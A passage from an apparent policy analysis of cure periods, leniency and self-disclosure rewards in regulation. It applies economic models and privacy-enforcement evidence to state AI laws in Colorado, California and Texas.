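Kaplow and Shavell prove this more generally. Without confessions, a company breaks the rule if its benefit is at least the expected fine, which is the full fine multiplied by the chance of inspection. If violators can confess for a reduced fine, they do so when it is no higher than the expected fine. Setting the reduced fine equal to the expected fine therefore leaves the number of violations unchanged, and the regulator no longer has to inspect those who confess.

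The regulator still has to inspect the companies that don't confess. In the example, all 80 companies it inspects are innocent, but if it stopped inspecting, companies would stop confessing. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare the cost of these inspections to that of a peacetime army and suggest that enthusiasts for disclosure tend to overlook it.

Handling the confessions also costs money. The regulator now collects 200 fines instead of 20, and if each costs more than $1,000 to process, the extra 180 cost more than the $180,000 saved. But confessed violations may cost less to handle. The economist Arun Malik analyzed self-reporting independently in a 1993 article. According to *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005), he argued that a confessed violation is probably cheaper to punish, because the government needs less evidence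 and the company is less likely to fight the penalty.

A company might also confess to a small violation to distract attention from a large one. Kaplow and Shavell would therefore keep inspecting companies that confess, but less often the more serious the violation they admit. Companies that admit nothing would face the most inspections, and those that admit the worst violations would face none. The concern is practical, since *Big field, small potatoes* (2004) found that the typical violation companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy was relatively minor.

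Confessions can also bring earlier repairs, a benefit Kaplow and Shavell mention but leave out of their model. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that companies that report can clean up immediately, while those that stay silent clean up only when the authorities catch them. In the worked example, the company repairs the failure one time in ten if it waits and every time if it takes the waiver. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, notes that in Innes's model this benefit can justify leniency even if the regulator saves nothing on enforcement. Earlier repair should matter most for failures that do more harm the longer they last.

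### When companies don't know what they would confess

Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators know what they have done, though they acknowledge that a company may not realize, for example, that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. AI developers often don't know about a violation either, because a model can behave badly in situations nobody has tried.

The company in the worked example would not search if confessing reduced its fine to $100,000, because searching, fixing and paying the fine would cost $170,000, compared with $105,000 for waiting. The reduced fine would have to be below $35,000, because the discount must cover both the search and a repair that the company would probably avoid by waiting.

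Pfaff and Sanchirico show why ordinary fines don't solve this problem. In their model, unlike in the worked example, a repair ends the company's liability. Suppose a failure does $200,000 of harm and the chance of detection is 50% for a company that has searched. A fine of $400,000 then makes the company expect to pay $200,000 if it leaves the failure in place, which gives it the right incentive to repair what it has found.

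But a company that has not searched faces only a 10% chance of the same fine, so its expected fine is $40,000. It will not spend $70,000 on a search and a repair, even though doing so would spare the public $200,000 of harm. Searching can also turn up failures that would cost more to fix than the harm they do. The company would reasonably leave these alone, but having found them, it would be more likely to pay a fine for them.

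Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic solution is two fines. In this case, a company that had searched would pay $400,000 and one that had not would pay $2 million, so both would face an expected fine of $200,000 for an unrepaired failure. Unlike the EPA, they would give the lower fine to any company that had searched, even if it had neither reported nor repaired what it found.

But a regulator can rarely tell how hard a company has looked for its own violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using indirect evidence, starting with how the regulator detected the violation. In their illustration, the regulator catches 30% of violators that have searched, and in 70% of those cases it finds revealing internal documents. It catches 15% of violators that have not searched, and finds such documents in only 20% of those cases. Suppose the fine is one and a third times the harm when there are documents and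 eight times the harm when there are none. Both kinds of company then face an expected fine equal to the harm. Prosecutors might find it hard to accept that incriminating documents would reduce the fine.

Disclosure can also be evidence that a company searched for failures, since it can't report one it hasn't found. This works only if the reports are truthful, and Pfaff and Sanchirico worry that companies would disclose moderate problems to keep regulators away from serious ones. Finally, they propose punishing ignorance directly, with an extra fine for any failure that the company would have fixed if it had known about it. For AI, this could mean a higher penalty for a flaw that a cheap, standard test would have revealed. The regulator would need to know roughly what repairs cost, which may be hard to estimate for a new kind of model.

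### Does forgiveness weaken prevention?

Environmental groups argue that many of these protections give polluters a "free pass" and remove their incentive to avoid violations, according to *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*. The worked example partly supports this objection. Without leniency, a failure costs the company $105,000 on average, so it would pay up to that much to prevent one. If it searches routinely and can count on a full waiver, a failure costs only the $50,000 repair, so any preventive measure that costs between $50,000 and $105,000 is no longer worth buying.

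A small fine for disclosed failures restores some of the lost incentive. If the company is sure there is a failure to find, it will still search when the fine is just under $35,000. A failure then costs it almost $85,000, which is $20,000 less than the original incentive. That gap equals the cost of the search. If a failure is less likely, the fine must be lower to keep the company searching, and the gap is wider.

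Murphy and Stranlund tested this trade-off in a computer lab. Participants chose their chance of an accident, from 5% to 95%, and earned less if they chose a lower one. They faced random audits and were fined if an audit uncovered an accident. In six of the seven versions of the experiment, they could also report accidents themselves. When participants learned for free whether an accident had happened, reducing the fine for self-reported accidents could bring in many reports without making participants less careful. When they had to pay to find out, getting many reports meant having more accidents. Companies may respond more or less strongly than people in a lab, but the result agrees with the theory.

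A regulator can preserve the incentive to prevent failures by raising the fine for companies that don't come forward. If the fine in the worked example doubled to $2 million, waiting would cost the company $205,000. The regulator could then charge $55,000 for a disclosed failure. Searching, fixing and paying that fine would cost $125,000, so the company would still search. Each failure would cost it $105,000 in repairs and fines, as much as before there was any leniency.

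Arlen and Kraakman similarly recommend high penalties, with reductions for companies that monitor themselves and report what they find. Even a company that did everything right would still owe the harm divided by the chance of detection. For $200,000 of harm and a 50% chance of detection, that is $400,000.

But the law has to allow higher fines, and the AI acts in Colorado and California cap theirs. A legislature that added a waiver without raising such a cap might lead companies to search harder for failures but do less to prevent them. Accepting somewhat more failures could make sense if companies caught them within days instead of years, but not if a single failure could do irreversible harm.

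The EPA's policy limits how much leniency weakens prevention, because the agency still collects what the company gained from the violation. Stafford points out that a facility therefore gains nothing by deliberately skipping its waste samples and then disclosing the lapse. The policy also denies credit if the same or a closely related violation occurred at the facility within the past three years, which makes it hard to rely on repeated forgiveness. But collecting the gain also gives companies less reason to search for violations. The company in the worked example would stop searching if it had to repay more than $35,000.

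Some regulators also reward disclosure with fewer inspections, which is riskier. In Stafford's model, which covers both accidental and deliberate violations, lighter enforcement after a disclosure leads companies to find and fix more accidental violations. It can also reduce deliberate violations, but under other plausible conditions companies disclose their accidental violations while committing more deliberate ones.

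### Why businesses and legislators want cure periods

Most of these arguments support rewards for self-disclosure. A cure period starts only after a regulator's notice, so it needs a different defense, usually that companies often break new laws by mistake. The Network Advertising Initiative makes this kind of argument for patience, and so does the EU when it cites late technical standards.

The case for leniency is stronger when a rule's terms are unclear. Pfaff and Sanchirico observe that complex technical requirements can make it hard for a company to know whether it is complying. Suppose a business tells job applicants that software will help assess them, but it isn't sure that its notice is detailed enough for Colorado's act. Testing the software won't settle the question, but a letter from the attorney general would. If the business then corrected the notice, a fine for having guessed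 wrong would add little.

Small firms have the most to fear from such mistakes. A $20,000 review is a minor expense for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but it could be a start-up's entire legal budget. The start-up is also less likely to employ someone who has read the statute. If honest errors could bankrupt the start-up, it might avoid the state. This is a better argument for a cure right limited to small firms than for the one in Texas, which gives the largest developers the same sixty days.

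A notice is most useful when the regulator knows something the company does not, such as how the regulator interprets a vague term. But the company could usually have found a hidden flaw in a model before the regulator did.

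## The case that leniency rewards waiting

A right to cure gives a company little reason to look for its own violations. If it can wait for a notice and then fix a first violation without penalty, it can save money by leaving the search to the regulator.

### Why the first violation is free

In the worked example, searching for the failure costs $20,000, fixing it costs $50,000, the fine is $1 million, and outsiders have a 10% chance of detecting the failure. If a quiet repair ends the company's liability and there is no leniency, waiting costs $105,000 on average, while searching and fixing cost $70,000, so the company searches.

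Under a cure right that forgives everything, a company that waits pays only for the repair, and only if someone detects the failure. With a 10% chance of detection and a $50,000 repair, waiting costs $5,000 on average, compared with $70,000 for searching now. The company therefore stops searching, and the failure stays in place nine times out of ten.

Even if the regulator caught every violation, waiting would cost $50,000, which is still $20,000 less than searching. A larger fine would not change this, because a company that cures in time never pays it.

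The same logic applies to a failure the company already knows about, since fixing it today costs $50,000 and waiting costs $5,000. Colorado's exception for knowing violations would make an immediate repair worthwhile in this example if the company thinks the state has more than a 45% chance of proving the company knew about the failure. But the exception also gives the company a reason not to test.

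If the company remains liable for what happened before a quiet repair, it would wait even without a cure right, so the right does not reduce searching. The right does weaken prevention, because it lowers the average cost of a failure from $105,000 to $5,000, and the company then has no financial reason to spend more than $5,000 on preventing one.

### What attorneys general and consumer groups said

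Xavier Becerra made much the same argument in 2019 as California's attorney general. He was sponsoring a bill to remove a provision of the state's new privacy law that gave companies 30 days to fix a violation before the attorney general could sue. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 561 (Jackson)* (2019), quotes his warning that companies might "break the law as a business decision" because an early violation was unlikely to be detected and fixing it later could cost less than complying from the start.

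Becerra also thought the cure right was unfair to companies that complied early. In the worked example, an honest company spends $65,000 more than a competitor that waits. Hannah-Beth Jackson, the senator who wrote the bill, called the right a "get out of jail free card". Advertising associations replied that it was a powerful incentive to adjust quickly, but the committee thought it was more likely to encourage companies to ignore the law when that was profitable and rely on a cure if the state found out. The two sides were partly talking about different things, since the advertisers meant how quickly companies fix violations after a notice and the committee meant whether they comply before getting one.

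Consumer advocates worried most about violations that nobody outside the company can see. Consumers Union's *Letter to California Lawmakers on Consumer Privacy Act* pointed out that consumers cannot detect many bad privacy practices, so a company might stop only once someone discovered them. New Jersey's cure letters suggest that regulators also tend to look for violations that are easy to see. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Data Privacy Law Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's review of ten letters, found that almost all the violations concerned public privacy notices and website links. A hiring model that scores older applicants too low would be much harder to spot from outside.

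In *Testimony in Opposition to L.D. 1973*, Maine's attorney general, Aaron Frey, told legislators that companies could violate the proposed privacy law "with impunity" as long as they stopped when the state caught them. In Washington state, consumer groups objected in a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2021) that the cure right would also make it harder to obtain redress for consumers. A repair protects future customers without compensating the people the company has already harmed.

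Advocates are still making these arguments. In April 2026, Consumer Reports asked Alabama's governor to veto a privacy bill, partly because the bill would not make companies "comply the first time around" (Alabama Political Reporter, 2026). Consumer Reports has also criticized the cure right in the SECURE Data Act, a federal privacy bill.

These arguments were mostly predictions about how companies would behave. California's law had not taken effect when Becerra criticized it, so nobody could yet cite a company that had waited for a notice.

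Still, at least five states, including California, have stopped guaranteeing a cure period in their privacy laws. ITIF's *The State of Privacy* (2026), a report from a technology policy think tank, counts ten states that guarantee one and eleven, including those five, that leave the decision to the attorney general.

### What would make searching pay

Searching for failures becomes worthwhile only if a company that waits can lose something that a cure does not restore. The table is again based on the assumption that a company that finds and fixes its own failure owes nothing more.

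| Rule | Average cost of waiting | Cost of searching and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Cure forgives everything | $5,000 | $70,000 |
| Company has already used its only cure | $105,000 | $70,000 |
| Company must still pay for $200,000 of harm | $25,000 | $70,000 |
| Company must still pay $10,000 a day for a 100-day violation | $105,000 | $70,000 |
| Attorney general allows a cure half the time | $55,000 | $70,000 |

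Limiting each company to one cure works only after the company has used it. If failures come one at a time, a company can ignore them until its first notice and then start searching. Before the notice, each failure costs it at most $50,000, and afterwards each costs $70,000, the same as if it had searched from the beginning. So it loses nothing by waiting for the first notice, which at a 10% detection rate would arrive, on average, with the tenth failure.

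If the company must pay for the harm, searching is cheaper than waiting once the harm exceeds $650,000 at a 10% detection rate, or $90,000 at a 50% rate. Better detection therefore helps once the cure no longer forgives everything. California already has a similar rule for data breaches. According to ITIF, a company that cures within 30 days can avoid the preset damages of $100 to $750 per consumer, but consumers can still sue for their actual losses.

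A daily penalty gives the company a reason to search sooner, provided it runs from the start of the violation rather than from the notice. If companies still owed Texas's daily penalties of $2,000 to $40,000 after a cure, the lowest rate would make searching worthwhile for violations that would otherwise last more than 325 days, and the highest for those that would last 17 days or more. A legislature that kept the penalties after a cure would also need to at least partly exempt companies that find their own failures, or searching would become more expensive too.

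Letting the attorney general decide whether to allow a cure works only if companies expect refusals. In the example, the attorney general would have to refuse more than 65% of the time. If the detection rate were 30%, refusing about 18% of the time would be enough.

### Grace windows and the temptation to start late

A grace window gives companies less reason to wait, because they know when it is due to end. Once the penalties apply, waiting costs $105,000 again, so the company has a reason to search eventually, but also to start as late as it can. Waiting lets it keep its money for longer, and it never has to spend it if legislators repeal the rule. If the company thinks there is a 25% chance of repeal, waiting saves it an average of $17,500 of the $70,000 it would otherwise spend. Companies that did nothing about Colorado's 2024 AI act would have saved money this way.

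Companies can improve their odds by lobbying for more time, as the US Chamber of Commerce did in Colorado. Technology companies have the means to lobby states. *State of Privacy 2025* (2025), by EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, reports that the news outlet The Markup identified 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for five large technology companies and industry groups in 31 states that considered privacy bills in 2021 and 2022. That count covers all lobbying on privacy bills, so it does not show how much was aimed at delays.

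Connecticut offers some evidence of late starts. Its governor signed a privacy law in May 2022, and the duties began in July 2023. The attorney general's office publicized the law in the meantime. But after the law took effect, the staff found privacy policies that did not mention consumers' new rights, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024). Almost fourteen months should have been enough to add a few paragraphs to a website, though some of these companies may not have heard of the law.

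Connecticut then gave companies a sixty-day cure right until the end of 2024. A company could therefore have ignored a curable problem for more than two and a half years after the signing and avoided any penalty by fixing it within sixty days of a notice. Companies can use a grace window and a temporary cure right one after the other, though legislators may think of them as two modest concessions.

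Private lawsuits can shorten a grace window. California's privacy duties began in January 2020, but the attorney general could not enforce them until July 2020 or six months after issuing the rules, whichever came first. From January, however, consumers could sue over data breaches, and Hunton Privacy Blog's *CCPA Amendment Bill Seeks to Expand Private Right of Action* (2019) advised businesses to be ready by that month.

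### When disclosure replaces compliance

In Stafford's model, self-disclosure credits can also encourage waiting, but of a different kind. They do not excuse a first violation in the same way, because a company must report the violation before the regulator finds it.

In the model, a regulator divides factories into a group in good standing and a target group that it inspects more often. Each factory decides whether to pay to control its pollution or deliberately pollute, and whether to pay for audits that reveal accidental spills. Leniency covers only accidental spills. A factory that discloses one pays a lower fine and may also leave the target group, an assumption that fits Stafford's earlier finding that disclosure reduced the chance of later inspections.

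In Stafford's illustrative numbers, the regulator inspects 5% of factories in good standing and 25% of targeted factories in each period. A clean inspection gives a targeted factory a 20% chance of returning to good standing. Disclosing a spill gives it an 80% chance, provided no inspection has caught it polluting deliberately, and cuts the fine from 10,000 to 100. (The model has no currency.)

Consider a factory in good standing that would pay 78 per period for pollution controls and 130 for audits, including any cleanup. Stafford's formulas give these long-run costs, with future payments discounted:

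| The factory's policy | Long-run cost |
|---|---|
| Always control pollution, never audit | 1,046 |
| Pollute while in good standing; control pollution when targeted; never audit | 1,057 |
| Pollute while in good standing; control pollution, audit and disclose when targeted, with leniency | 1,028 |

Without leniency, the factory always controls its pollution, but with leniency its cheapest policy is to pollute until an inspector catches it, and only then to install controls, audit and disclose any spills. Because disclosure makes it cheaper to regain good standing, the factory has less reason to protect its record.

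Leniency can also have the opposite effect. Some factories that would otherwise neither control their pollution nor audit start doing both when they are in the target group. They do so because disclosure doesn't help them if an inspector finds a deliberate violation. Stafford finds that either effect occurs only within a fairly small range of costs, but many real factories might fall within it. Without data on those costs, the model cannot predict whether leniency would reduce pollution overall.

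The model gives regulators reason to be careful about promising lighter scrutiny to AI developers that report their failures. A developer could report accidental lapses in testing while deliberately skimping on more expensive safeguards. The model also gives regulators reason not to judge such a policy by the number of disclosures. For example, raising the fine for spills that inspectors discover can lead to more audits and repairs but fewer disclosures.

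### Why companies might not wait

Not every company makes these calculations. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) distinguishes companies that break the law deliberately, and need a credible threat, from those that lack information, and may respond better to guidance. A cure notice suits the second group. In Connecticut, some companies that received notices improved their privacy disclosures beyond what the state had requested.

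ITIF makes a similar case for a guaranteed cure, arguing that it lets companies that want to comply fix their mistakes without penalty and leaves regulators free to pursue those that willfully ignore the law. But a right to cure like the one in Texas's AI act also protects willful violators. ITIF also objects that a discretionary cure punishes companies regardless of intent. However, an attorney general with discretion can consider intent. FindLaw's *Connecticut General Statutes § 42-529e*, part of the state's law on minors' data, includes among the relevant factors whether human or technical error probably caused the violation.

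Customers, insurers, journalists and private plaintiffs may also punish a company, and a cure does not restore lost sales or undo a higher insurance premium. In the worked example, searching is worthwhile only if these losses exceed $650,000 per detected failure. Losses that large are plausible for a well-known AI developer whose product injures someone, but much less so for an obscure supplier of hiring software.

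Journalists and advocacy groups can also alert the regulator. In Connecticut, media reports and consumer complaints about a grocery store's biometric software led to a cure notice, as did a Mozilla Foundation report on data collection by cars. But under a full cure right, being caught more often won't by itself make a company search for failures. Bad publicity gives it a reason to search only if the publicity harms the company, and cure notices may get little attention. New Jersey sent its first letter in March 2025, and none became public until Troutman Pepper Locke requested copies a year later.

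Private lawsuits can have more force. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund report that a suit under Illinois's biometric privacy law forced Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, to stop selling to private businesses. But of the 21 state privacy laws that ITIF compares, only California's lets consumers sue, and only over data breaches. The Texas AI act does not allow private suits. A company whose hiring model discriminates may still face private suits under older laws, so the threat depends on the type of failure.

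Companies can learn from notices sent to others. Troutman Pepper Locke published the most common faults in New Jersey's letters and urged businesses to correct them before the cure right expired on 1 July 2026. Such advice makes searching cheaper. But even if the search cost nothing instead of $20,000, a company with a full cure right would still save money by waiting, since the repair costs $50,000. The advice should have more effect once the right has expired. It mostly helps companies find the kinds of fault that regulators have already noticed.

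The best reply is that regulators have few staff. Connecticut's privacy team had six attorneys, who also reviewed about 1,800 data breach notices in 2023. IAPP's *Washington Senate committee hears input on WPA's $1.4M funding allocation* reports that Ian Goodhew, representing Google at a Washington hearing, argued that a cure could restore consumers' rights within 30 days instead of after years in court.

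Suppose 1,000 companies each have the failure in the example, and an agency can afford either 100 letters or five lawsuits. The letters would lead to 100 repairs, and the lawsuits to only five. With a 0.5% chance of a lawsuit, waiting would cost a company $5,250 on average, far too little to make the other companies search. If the agency could bring 67 lawsuits, that average cost would rise above $70,000, and all 1,000 companies would have reason to search.

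A very small agency may well do more good with letters than with lawsuits, but it can send letters without guaranteeing companies a cure period. An attorney general with discretion over whether to allow a cure can send the same 100 letters and still sue a company that was waiting for one before fixing its failures.

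## The case that leniency works only under a credible threat

An attorney general who can send a letter now and sue later combines forgiveness with punishment. On the third view of leniency, neither works well alone. Companies have a reason to hide what they find if they will be punished for it with no chance of forgiveness. But a waiver is worth only as much as the penalty they would otherwise expect to pay.

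### Persuasion first, with penalties behind it

The best-known version of this view is responsive regulation, which Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed as a way out of a long dispute between regulators who prefer to punish and those who prefer to persuade. Some managers obey a rule only when it is profitable, many obey because it is the law, and the same manager may do either at different times. The first group can easily exploit a regulator that only persuades, while a regulator that starts with punishment offends the second group and wastes money. For example, a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

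Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend a strategy called tit for tat. The regulator cooperates until a company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again. They arrange the regulator's responses in a pyramid. Most cases should end at the bottom, with persuasion. The steps above that are, in order, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the license and permanent loss of the license.

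Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to the 5% was credible. This was an official's impression, not a measurement, but it explains why supporters of the theory fear that an agency that cannot punish the few cheats may also lose the compliance of the much larger group watching what happens to them.

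The first step of the pyramid fails without the later ones because a company that negotiates over a repair postpones the cost and may win concessions. If a warning letter can lead only to more letters, the company loses nothing by stalling. Delay hurts the company only if each refusal brings a heavier penalty or more inspections.

A severe penalty doesn't by itself make a threat credible. If an agency's only real power is to take a television station off the air, it can hardly use that power for an ordinary offense, and the station knows this. A regulator that could only ban a popular AI model would have the same problem. Frequent small fines don't help much either. Ayres and Braithwaite think the US workplace safety agency's petty fines destroyed cooperation without deterring anyone.

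Their evidence comes largely from interviews and observation in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. They also draw on a survey of 96 Australian agencies, some of which had enormous powers and almost never used them. The survey could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others, and so could not show whether the threat made persuasion work.

### Harrington's two groups

The economist Winston Harrington modeled a similar idea mathematically in 1988. He wanted to explain why US factories seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though regulators rarely inspected them and seldom fined the violators they found. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) reports that Connecticut regulators issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year but imposed only 21 penalties, averaging $221.

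In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into a lightly watched group and a heavily watched one. It moves a firm to the heavily watched group after catching it in a violation, and may move it back after it passes an inspection. Each firm then decides, period by period, whether complying is worth the cost. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, use these numbers, in an invented currency:

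| | Lightly watched | Heavily watched |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection in each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if an inspector finds a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Average fine for violating | 10 | 150 |
| What an inspection can change | Violators move to the heavily watched group | Compliant firms have a 90% chance of moving back |

Suppose complying costs 200 per period. That is more than the average fine in either group, so a firm that considered only one period at a time would never comply. But a heavily watched firm that complies has a 45% chance of returning to the lightly watched group (a 50% chance of inspection times a 90% chance of release). If the firm counts each period's costs at 90% of the previous period's, being in the lightly watched group saves it about 277 in the long run, and the chance of returning there next period is worth about 112 after that discount. Complying costs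 only 50 more than the average fine in the heavily watched group, so the firm is better off complying while it is there.

So the firm complies while the regulator watches it closely, and starts violating again when the close watch ends. Over many periods it complies about 31% of the time, although its fines average only about 7 per period. If the regulator instead spread the same number of inspections evenly, it would inspect each firm 29% of the time. Even if it fined the firm 300 for every violation it found, the fines would average about 88 per period, and the firm would never comply.

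The prospect of forgiveness helps deter violations. If passing an inspection gave the firm only a 10% chance of release, it would be cheaper to stay in the heavily watched group and keep violating. Stafford added self-disclosure to this kind of system, so factories in that model could regain good standing by disclosing violations.

### How well the model holds up

In Harrington's model, the firm in the example still violates more than two-thirds of the time, and it does so while it is in good standing. When Cason and Gangadharan tested these numbers on students, the model predicted 100% compliance in the heavily watched group and zero in the other. Participants complied 63% and 11% of the time, so they responded to the threat, but less sharply than predicted.

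In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Raymond (1999) found that Harrington's results depend heavily on firms being identical and having known compliance costs. Those results may not hold if costs are uncertain and the regulator knows less about them than the firms do. This matters for AI because a regulator is unlikely to know what it would cost a developer to retrain a model.

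Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* (1999) offers a rival explanation for lenient enforcement, in which an agency tolerates violations in one area to obtain compliance in another. Suppose a firm must follow two rules, each costing 15 to obey, and the maximum fine for breaking either is 10. If the agency punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the agency offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts and pays 15.

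The original puzzle may also be weaker than it looks. Official records can count a factory as compliant merely because nobody has shown otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 government report that estimated only 3% of sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

In *A dissolving paradox*, Nyborg and Telle (2004) looked more closely at Norway, where inspections and fines were also rare. Firms often committed minor violations, which brought little punishment, but serious violations were uncommon and carried a credible threat of harsh punishment. Norway's pollution agency usually began with a warning letter and a deadline, much like a cure notice. If the firm documented its compliance in time, the agency normally took no further action. Otherwise, it could fine the firm, withdraw its permit or ask for a prosecution. This pattern fits the third view, but Harrington's two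 groups aren't needed to explain it, and serious violations may be rarer for other reasons too.

The best evidence that escalation itself matters comes from US air pollution rules. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that leaked benzene in 2011 after someone closed the wrong valve. The authorities classed the refinery as a high-priority violator and doubled the fine for its next small release. It left that status in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control.

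In the 2020 version of their study, Blundell and colleagues used seven years of data on industrial plants to estimate what would happen if fines did not escalate for repeat offenders. They estimated that pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that keeping damage at its existing level would take 519% more in fines. These results come from simulations, since no regulator removed the escalation, and they mainly concern investment in pollution control. They are little help in judging whether plants searched for failures nobody had noticed.

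### When a full waiver makes searching worthwhile

A company saves money by searching for a failure only if outsiders are likely enough to find it first. In the worked example, a company that searches for the failure, fixes it and receives a full waiver for reporting it pays $70,000. A company that waits pays $1,050,000 for the fine and the repair if outsiders find the failure, and nothing if they don't. Searching is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of outside detection is above $70,000 ÷ $1,050,000, or about 6.7%.

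| Chance that outsiders find the failure | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,500 | Wait |
| 5% | $52,500 | Wait |
| 10% | $105,000 | Search |
| 30% | $315,000 | Search |

The threshold is higher if the company isn't sure there is a failure to find. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of a failure, outsiders must have at least an 8.6% chance of detecting any failure that exists. If it thinks the chance of a failure is 10%, the threshold is about 24%.

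The threshold also depends on the size of the fine. A $2 million fine would lower the original threshold to 3.4%. With a $20,000 fine, the maximum for one violation under Colorado's AI act, the threshold would be 100%, because the fine and the repair together cost only $70,000. But if the state counted 1,000 rejected applicants as 1,000 violations, the maximum fine would be $20 million and the threshold about 0.35%. How a court counts violations could matter more than the terms of the waiver.

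Inspections are the most direct way to raise the chance of detection, but they may improve compliance only at companies that have been inspected. Telle's *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* reports a small field experiment in Norway in which announcing more frequent audits had no effect on compliance, but auditing a firm substantially improved its later compliance.

Employees can find problems that an inspector would miss. Ayres and Braithwaite report that mine safety managers and nursing directors often took inspectors aside and pointed out problems that head office had refused to pay to fix. Friendly inspectors received more of these tips. But Ayres and Braithwaite argue that insiders also inform because they fear punishment themselves, a motive that disappears if the agency never punishes anyone. The anonymous reporting channels in California and Illinois might help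 employees raise problems inside the company, but they don't replace a regulator that acts on what employees tell it.

Outside researchers who have access to a model can test it without the developer's cooperation. If one developer reports that its model evaded monitoring in a certain way, the regulator can also ask other developers whether they have checked for the same problem.

Several weak sources of detection can together be enough. Suppose inspections, researchers, whistleblowers and other companies' reports each have an independent 2% chance of exposing the failure. The combined chance is about 7.8%, which is above the threshold. If any one source disappears, the combined chance falls to 5.9%, which is below the threshold, and the company waits.

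But the threshold applies separately to each kind of failure, so a company might have reason to check its public privacy notice but not its hiring model's scores.

Leniency can also be designed to make detection more likely. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, study groups of wrongdoers whose penalty discounts depend on who reports first. The resulting race to report speeds up detection. A developer and an employer that both knew about a flaw in a hiring model could face a similar race if only the first to report it received the full waiver.

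More outside pressure is not always better, though. Heyes points out that private lawsuits can weaken a system like Harrington's, because the agency deliberately spares some violators to give them a reason to stay in good standing. More frequent inspections can also lead companies to spend money making their operations harder to inspect. An AI developer, for example, could keep fewer test records or give researchers less access. Heyes recommends less frequent but more thorough inspections, which give companies a reason to choose more transparent technology.

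### Few inspectors, rich companies and uncertain motives

The third view requires a lot from regulators, many of which have few staff. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask what help theories such as the pyramid offer agencies that struggle to detect violations and deploy their staff. The pyramid mostly guides what a regulator should do after finding a violation, so it is less useful when a hiring model has a flaw that nobody outside the company has seen.

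A weak agency can bluff for a while. Ayres and Braithwaite describe British water pollution inspectors who emphasized the humiliation of a court appearance because the fines were tiny. But the bluff can fail against a company that is willing to go to court, and xAI's suit against Colorado suggests that AI developers may well be willing.

Companies may also learn from an agency's inactivity. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can audit regularly. Each period without an audit makes the firm doubt this more. After a long enough gap, it may start violating the rules, even if the inspector is capable and trying as hard as possible. An audit that finds nothing wrong can restore some deterrence, because it shows that the inspector can still act.

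John Braithwaite's website describes a later version of the pyramid, "networked escalation", for dealing with powerful corporations. A regulator too weak to escalate alone can recruit other agencies and civic groups. This would spread the work, but someone would still need the power to impose a serious penalty.

Whether a fine works on a rich company depends on how much the company gains by leaving the failure in place. Wealth alone does not make a fine ineffective, since even a rich company would rather pay $70,000 than an average of $105,000. But if the repair in the example cost $5 million, perhaps because the company had to delay a product, the threshold would rise from 6.7% to about 84%. A $1 million fine, the most California's frontier act allows per violation, would then give the company little reason to search.

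Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show in *Profitable Misconduct* that where deterrence is weak, discounts for companies that report their own misconduct can make it more profitable and so increase the harm it does. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that fines cannot deter some very lucrative offenses, and would have the regulator revoke the company's license instead. But the regulator cannot do this to a developer that needs no license to operate. A small company may also be unable to pay a large fine, and Heyes notes that some large corporations move their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets.

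Good faith is also hard to recognize. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator doesn't need to sort honest companies from dishonest ones in advance, because it can treat them all as honest at first and then respond to what they do. But this gives every dishonest company one round of leniency, which may be too much if the first failure causes irreversible harm. They acknowledge that the approach also fails with a profit-seeking company that deals with the regulator only once.

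Even a long relationship with a company may tell a regulator little about hidden failures, because a company that tested its model and found nothing has no more to report than one that never tested it. Disclosures are somewhat more informative. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance. But Telle found more violations in on-site audits than firms reported in self-audits, and concluded that some firms were evading the truth. To tell a careful company from one that never tested its model, a regulator would have to examine some of the companies that report nothing.

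## What companies did when privacy laws gave them time to cure

US state privacy regulators have sent cure notices since 2020 and have published some of the results. Most companies that received a notice fixed at least part of what it described, usually without paying anything. Much less is known about companies that never received one, though regulators in Connecticut and Oregon kept finding obvious faults among them a year or more after those states' laws took effect.

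### California: cures first, then fines

California's attorney general began enforcing the California Consumer Privacy Act on 1 July 2020. At the time, companies had 30 days after a notice to fix a violation. A year later, 75% of the companies that had received a notice had fixed the problem in time, according to Mintz's *California AG Releases Important CCPA Enforcement* (2021), a law firm's account of the attorney general's press conference. The other 25% were either still within their 30 days or under investigation, so the final rate could have been well above 75%.

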